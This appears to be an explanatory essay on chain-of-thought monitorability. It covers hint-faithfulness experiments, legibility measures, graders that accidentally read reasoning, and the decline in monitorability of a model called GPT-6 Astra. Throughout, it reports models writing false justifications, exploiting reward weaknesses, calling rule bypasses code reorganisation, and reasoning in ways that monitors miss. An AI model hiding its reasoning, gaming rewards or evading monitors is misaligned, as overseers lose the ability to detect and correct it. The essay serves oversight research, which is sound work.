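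The 2025 paper had about forty authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They warned that this means of oversight might not last, partly because more training on results alone could move traces away from readable English. They cited the picture-game study by Lazaridou and colleagues as a precedent. They also recommended that developers measure how well people can monitor a model, publish the results, and consider going back to an earlier version if monitoring becomes harder during training.

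A clean reasoning trace doesn't prove that a model is safe. Some dangerous acts may need little reasoning, and a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down.

### Readable traces that omit what decided the answer

A trace is faithful if it reports what determined the answer. Researchers often test this by adding a hint to a question and checking whether the model's answer changes. If it does, a faithful trace should show the hint's influence.

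In April 2025 Anthropic ran this test on two models. According to Exame, when the models had used the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. The models often wrote false arguments for those answers without mentioning the hint. Such an argument can be fluent and easy to follow, so a reader who judged only its clarity would be misled about why the model gave its answer.

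Counting how often traces mention a hint may exaggerate how unfaithful they are. Suppose a hint points to answer C, and the model then evaluates C first and searches harder for reasons to accept it. The hint has shaped the written steps even though the trace never mentions it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that hints can have this kind of effect. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the mention test passed other tests of faithfulness. A low rate of mentions therefore doesn't mean the rest of the reasoning is unrelated to the answer.

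Extra text can make a monitor worse. The UK's AI Security Institute asked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of simulated tasks in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. Exame notes that OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor an explanation for the decline. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses, or the two related models may have shared a blind spot, a risk the institute raises. In other published tests, reading the reasoning helped monitors find problems that the actions didn't reveal.

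A KL penalty, one of the usual remedies for drift, may also make a model's reasoning less faithful. Golechha, Black and Bloom told models about weaknesses in a coding task and asked them not to exploit those weaknesses, but the models learned to do so anyway during reinforcement learning. The model's reasoning matched what it did in the run without a KL penalty, but not in the run with one.

A comparison of two runs can't establish a general effect, but the formula for the KL penalty suggests how one could arise. Suppose two outputs contain the same cheating code, one after innocent-sounding reasoning and one after a frank admission. Both earn the same reward, so ideal training with the penalty keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the starting model. If the starting model rarely wrote frank admissions, the penalty helps keep them rare and preserves ordinary-looking text,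 whether or not that text is accurate.

Researchers can study a model's motives without relying on what the model says about them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) give models different beliefs about what a grader prefers and measure whether the models' behaviour changes. If a model's behaviour changes, it is responding to what it believes the grader prefers, even if its reasoning trace never mentions those preferences.

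### Three measures of legibility

Studies of legibility often measure different things under the same name. Suppose two models are asked for the total price of forty tickets at $12 each, with 25 per cent off, and both answer correctly. One writes "40 × 12 marinade 480, illusions three quarters, 360". The other writes "This question is straightforward, and the total is clearly $360."

| Measure | "Marinade" trace | "Straightforward" trace |
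|---|---|---|
| A grader's rating of clarity | Poor | Good |
| Help to a weaker model that sees the first half | It gets the subtotal, 480 | It gets nothing useful |
| Coverage of the two necessary steps | Both | Neither |

A grader's ratings are easy to collect and catch obvious nonsense. Jose's comparison of 14 models relied on such ratings. But if the grader rates only clarity, a well-written trace that leaves out the reasoning still gets full marks.

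*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests whether a weaker model can use a reasoning model's trace. The researchers collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They gave two small models increasing portions of each trace, from the first 2 per cent to the whole, and asked them to finish the problem. The main score is the small models' average accuracy across all these portions. Unlike in Sullivan and Koller's partial-trace test, the reader sees the question and is scored on whether it gets the right answer.

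More accurate models tended to score lower for usefulness to the small models, but the correlation was only −0.39. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b solved the most problems, 81 per cent, and came eleventh out of 12 for usefulness. Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, which both solved 70 per cent, came first and third. The paper's summary overstates the results in this table when it says that the best-performing models rank lowest.

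The ranking also differs from what the traces' wording might suggest. Apollo found none of o3's strange vocabulary in gpt-oss-120b, yet that model's traces were among the least useful to the small models. QwQ, whose traces Jose's grader had often marked as illegible, came fourth. The two studies used different questions and settings, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they fit the example of the tickets, in that a trace can contain strange words and still include the steps another reader needs.

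A trace can also help the weaker model by giving away the answer early. The researchers checked for this by using only the text before the correct answer first appeared, and the rankings stayed similar. They also found that their measure gave some indication of how well weak monitors could check traces in maths and logic, but was less informative for questions that depended on facts.

Coverage would measure whether a trace contains all the steps needed for its answer. The nearest established test is one of the three types of evaluation in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). Human experts list the few valid ways to solve a problem, such as the theorems a proof could use, and a monitor has to tell from the trace which steps the model took. This works only if the experts can list the valid ways, so it would be difficult to apply to an open-ended research task, where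 oversight may matter most.

A trace could do well on all three measures and still be unfaithful. For example, a model might copy an answer from a hint and then write a complete, clear solution that a weaker model could follow. Detecting this requires an experiment, such as adding or removing the hint. Experiments of this kind are another of OpenAI's three types of test.

### Graders that read the reasoning by accident

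Rewarding a model for reasoning that looks acceptable can teach it to hide what it would otherwise have written. Developers who want reasoning traces to stay informative therefore try to keep them out of the reward calculation. In 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had sometimes failed to do this.

During OpenAI's reinforcement learning, some of the models that scored outputs also had access to the reasoning behind them. OpenAI discovered the error after it built a system to look for such cases in past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader had scored 1.5 per cent of the training attempts. OpenAI asked Redwood Research to comment on a draft of its findings, and Redwood Research wrote *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* in response.

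OpenAI concluded that the error probably hadn't done much harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' results on OpenAI's monitoring tests stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant without the error and got the same monitoring result, but it didn't do this for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

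Redwood Research mostly agreed, and said the evidence removed about 80 per cent of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Its main reservation was about rare statements. Suppose the grader could read 1.5 per cent of the attempts, and the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1 per cent of those, receiving a lower score each time. This would affect 15 attempts in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times as large, apparently by mistake.) If the training run contained ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, those attempts would contain about 150 million tokens. The model might learn to stop mentioning the wish, and a test that averaged over ordinary traces would show no change.

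OpenAI had run experiments in which similar or greater pressure on traces did not change several of their properties, such as how confident they sounded. The reviewer accepts this evidence for those properties but notes that rare admissions might respond differently, and puts the chance that the error suppressed such admissions at around 3 per cent. Even if it did, the reviewer expects that the traces would still have revealed most harmful actions. The greater loss would be early evidence about the model's aims.

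How convincing this is depends on how much the reader trusts OpenAI. The review says the public evidence wouldn't persuade someone who assumed the company had selected it to look good. Anthropic's similar mistake was larger, exposing traces in 8 per cent of training episodes for three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, written before OpenAI's disclosure, praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem.

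Keeping graders from seeing the trace isn't enough to protect it. The review suggests two other influences may matter more than these accidents. New models are partly trained to imitate the outputs of older models, and could inherit those models' faults. Rewarding a polished final answer can also affect the reasoning behind it, because the same network produces both.

A developer who tried to correct drift by rewarding tidy English in the trace might get readable but less informative text. Korbak and colleagues include style and length among the properties of a trace that a reward could distort, although they also think some direct training of the reasoning might make models safer.

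### Two OpenAI training runs and GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is how well an overseer can tell what a system is doing from its reasoning and actions. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's 2025 post, measures it by taking the share of cases with a certain property, such as cheating, that the monitor detects, and multiplying it by the share of cases without that property that the monitor clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores zero, because it clears none of the honest work.

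In December 2025 OpenAI reported results from 13 evaluations with 24 test environments. In almost every setting, a monitor that could read the reasoning did much better than one that saw only actions and answers. Longer traces were generally easier to monitor.

OpenAI also tested saved versions of its models from two large reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose at the beginning and then changed little. This is evidence that readability does not always decline steadily as reward training continues, but OpenAI warned that it had tested only two runs and that much longer ones might behave differently. It listed random drift from noisy updates as one thing that could reduce monitorability.

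In the same study, OpenAI tried to isolate the effect of size. It trained a family of models that differed a hundredfold in the computing power used for their first stage of training, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning tasks. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and was easier to monitor. But it needed more computing power when it ran, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. OpenAI trained each size only once, so chance may account for some of the differences.

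Nine months later OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was substantially less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the drop came from shorter traces that left out or weakened the evidence a monitor needed, and Astra more often wrote almost nothing. In three sets of tests, the gap largely closed when both models had written long traces of similar length. Traces can lose information in this way without any change in what words mean.

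Some of the differences remained at equal length. In one set of health questions, information about a patient's opinion changed Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification. This resembles the hint experiments more than language drift.

The closest thing to drift appeared in coding tasks that were impossible under the stated rules. Astra often described working around a rule as ordinary code reorganisation, while Sol more openly called it bypassing the rule. OpenAI describes Astra's wording as "somewhat more ambiguous and less legible", and says it isn't necessarily evidence of deliberate concealment. Astra's phrases are normal programmers' English, so a test for strange vocabulary wouldn't catch them.

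Astra's actions were easier to interpret than Sol's when the monitor didn't have access to the reasoning. But when it had access to everything, it generally did worse with Astra than with Sol.

OpenAI released Astra because its other tests suggested that the model was less likely to misbehave. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the company's monitor found serious violations in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* objects that some of OpenAI's safety evidence comes from reading Astra's reasoning, which the company itself reports has become less informative.

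The objection matters for the comparison of 34 and 73. If, to use invented figures, the monitor caught 90 per cent of Sol's serious violations but only 45 per cent of Astra's, it would report half as many for Astra even if both models misbehaved equally often. Many serious violations, such as deleting stored data without permission, are visible from the actions alone, so the fall in violations may well be real, but the count is less certain than it looks.

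### Reward, architecture or capability

In September OpenAI linked Astra's decline to a greater ability to solve problems without writing anything down. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this ability with maths problems, rated by how long they take people to solve. Its results suggested that Astra, writing nothing down, could solve problems about ten times as long as earlier OpenAI models could, although Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

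Astra also had much more control over the form of its reasoning. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning traces, such as using only lowercase letters. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instructions in 60.9 per cent, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this control as a warning sign, because a model that can shape its reasoning may be able to make it less informative.

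Six months earlier, the evidence had looked more reassuring. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which almost every reasoning model failed to follow instructions to control its reasoning. OpenAI found that this control increased with model size but fell quickly with training after the text-prediction stage. In Astra, however, control rose during reinforcement learning.

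The network's design stays the same throughout a training run, so the rise in control across saved versions of Astra from a single run must have come from the training. A network with a different design might still have responded differently to the same reward. The rise also doesn't show that the training rewarded control, because reinforcement learning could have made Astra better at following instructions in general, including unusual ones about its reasoning. OpenAI says it is fairly confident that it didn't grade the traces to any significant extent.

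The dispute over Astra's design began when The Information, a technology news site, reported that the model used recurrent depth. This technique lets a network process the same text several times before it writes the next word. A network that could carry out 100 steps per token instead of 50 could complete the earlier 500-step calculation with five tokens instead of ten, so more of the reasoning would happen where nobody could read it.

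Greenblatt first thought this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He thought Astra made only limited use of the technique, and was mainly worried that OpenAI or its competitors would extend it until models needed almost no written reasoning. Others thought his reaction was excessive, because a small increase in depth is similar to adding layers to a network.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computation was within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes him as saying that monitoring could become harder "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". Elsewhere he named several such reasons, including better initial training, more skill at manipulating the reasoning process, and tasks that mix reasoning with tool use and messages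 to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which makes it harder to avoid supervising the reasoning too.

TNW (2026) points out that people on both sides of the argument worked together on the 2025 paper that called for protecting readable reasoning. Pachocki co-wrote it, as did Tomek Korbak, who has since joined OpenAI and attributes Astra's decline to a jump in intelligence.

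*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but argues that it can't explain all of it. The decline was larger than past trends suggested, apparently nobody had predicted it, and control over the trace had previously moved in the opposite direction during training. The essay suggests that recurrent depth may have contributed more than OpenAI believes, or that the company may have put pressure on the traces without noticing. It adds that newer training texts may contain many descriptions of AI companies reading their models' reasoning.

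These suspicions are reasonable, but none identifies a cause. A departure from a trend based on a few models could come from any large change between generations, and Astra differed from Sol in several ways at once. The essay also says it would be worse if OpenAI were right. A mistake in training can be corrected, but if ability alone reduces monitorability, every better model will be harder to supervise.

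OpenAI's explanation had broadened by November. Inc. Russia reports on a study of its models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, which links the loss of transparency to greater ability, design decisions, training methods and efforts to save computing power. If that report is accurate, the study conflicts with statements from September quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. Korbak said then that OpenAI believed Astra's monitorability fell because of greater intelligence, not changes in architecture, and Pachocki said the wider decline didn't depend on such changes either. Inc. Russia also reports that models with more control over their reasoning weren't always better at avoiding detection, so the researchers treat control as only an indirect measure of risk.

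Pressure to shorten reasoning may be especially hard to separate from reward. If developers penalise long traces or choose models that answer with fewer tokens, they favour models that omit any written step they can do without, even when no one objects to what the step says. More capable models can do without more steps, and deeper networks can do more computation between one word and the next.

To separate these influences, OpenAI could train versions of one model with and without recurrent depth on the same tasks, vary the length penalty within each design, and compare their traces at equal accuracy. It hasn't published such an experiment for Astra, and outsiders can't run it.

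OpenAI says it won't accept further losses of monitorability beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour extends beyond its training. It doesn't state the limit. Several critics want the leading companies to agree on a common limit, and some people on both sides, including Pachocki, have called for independent auditors to help enforce safety requirements.
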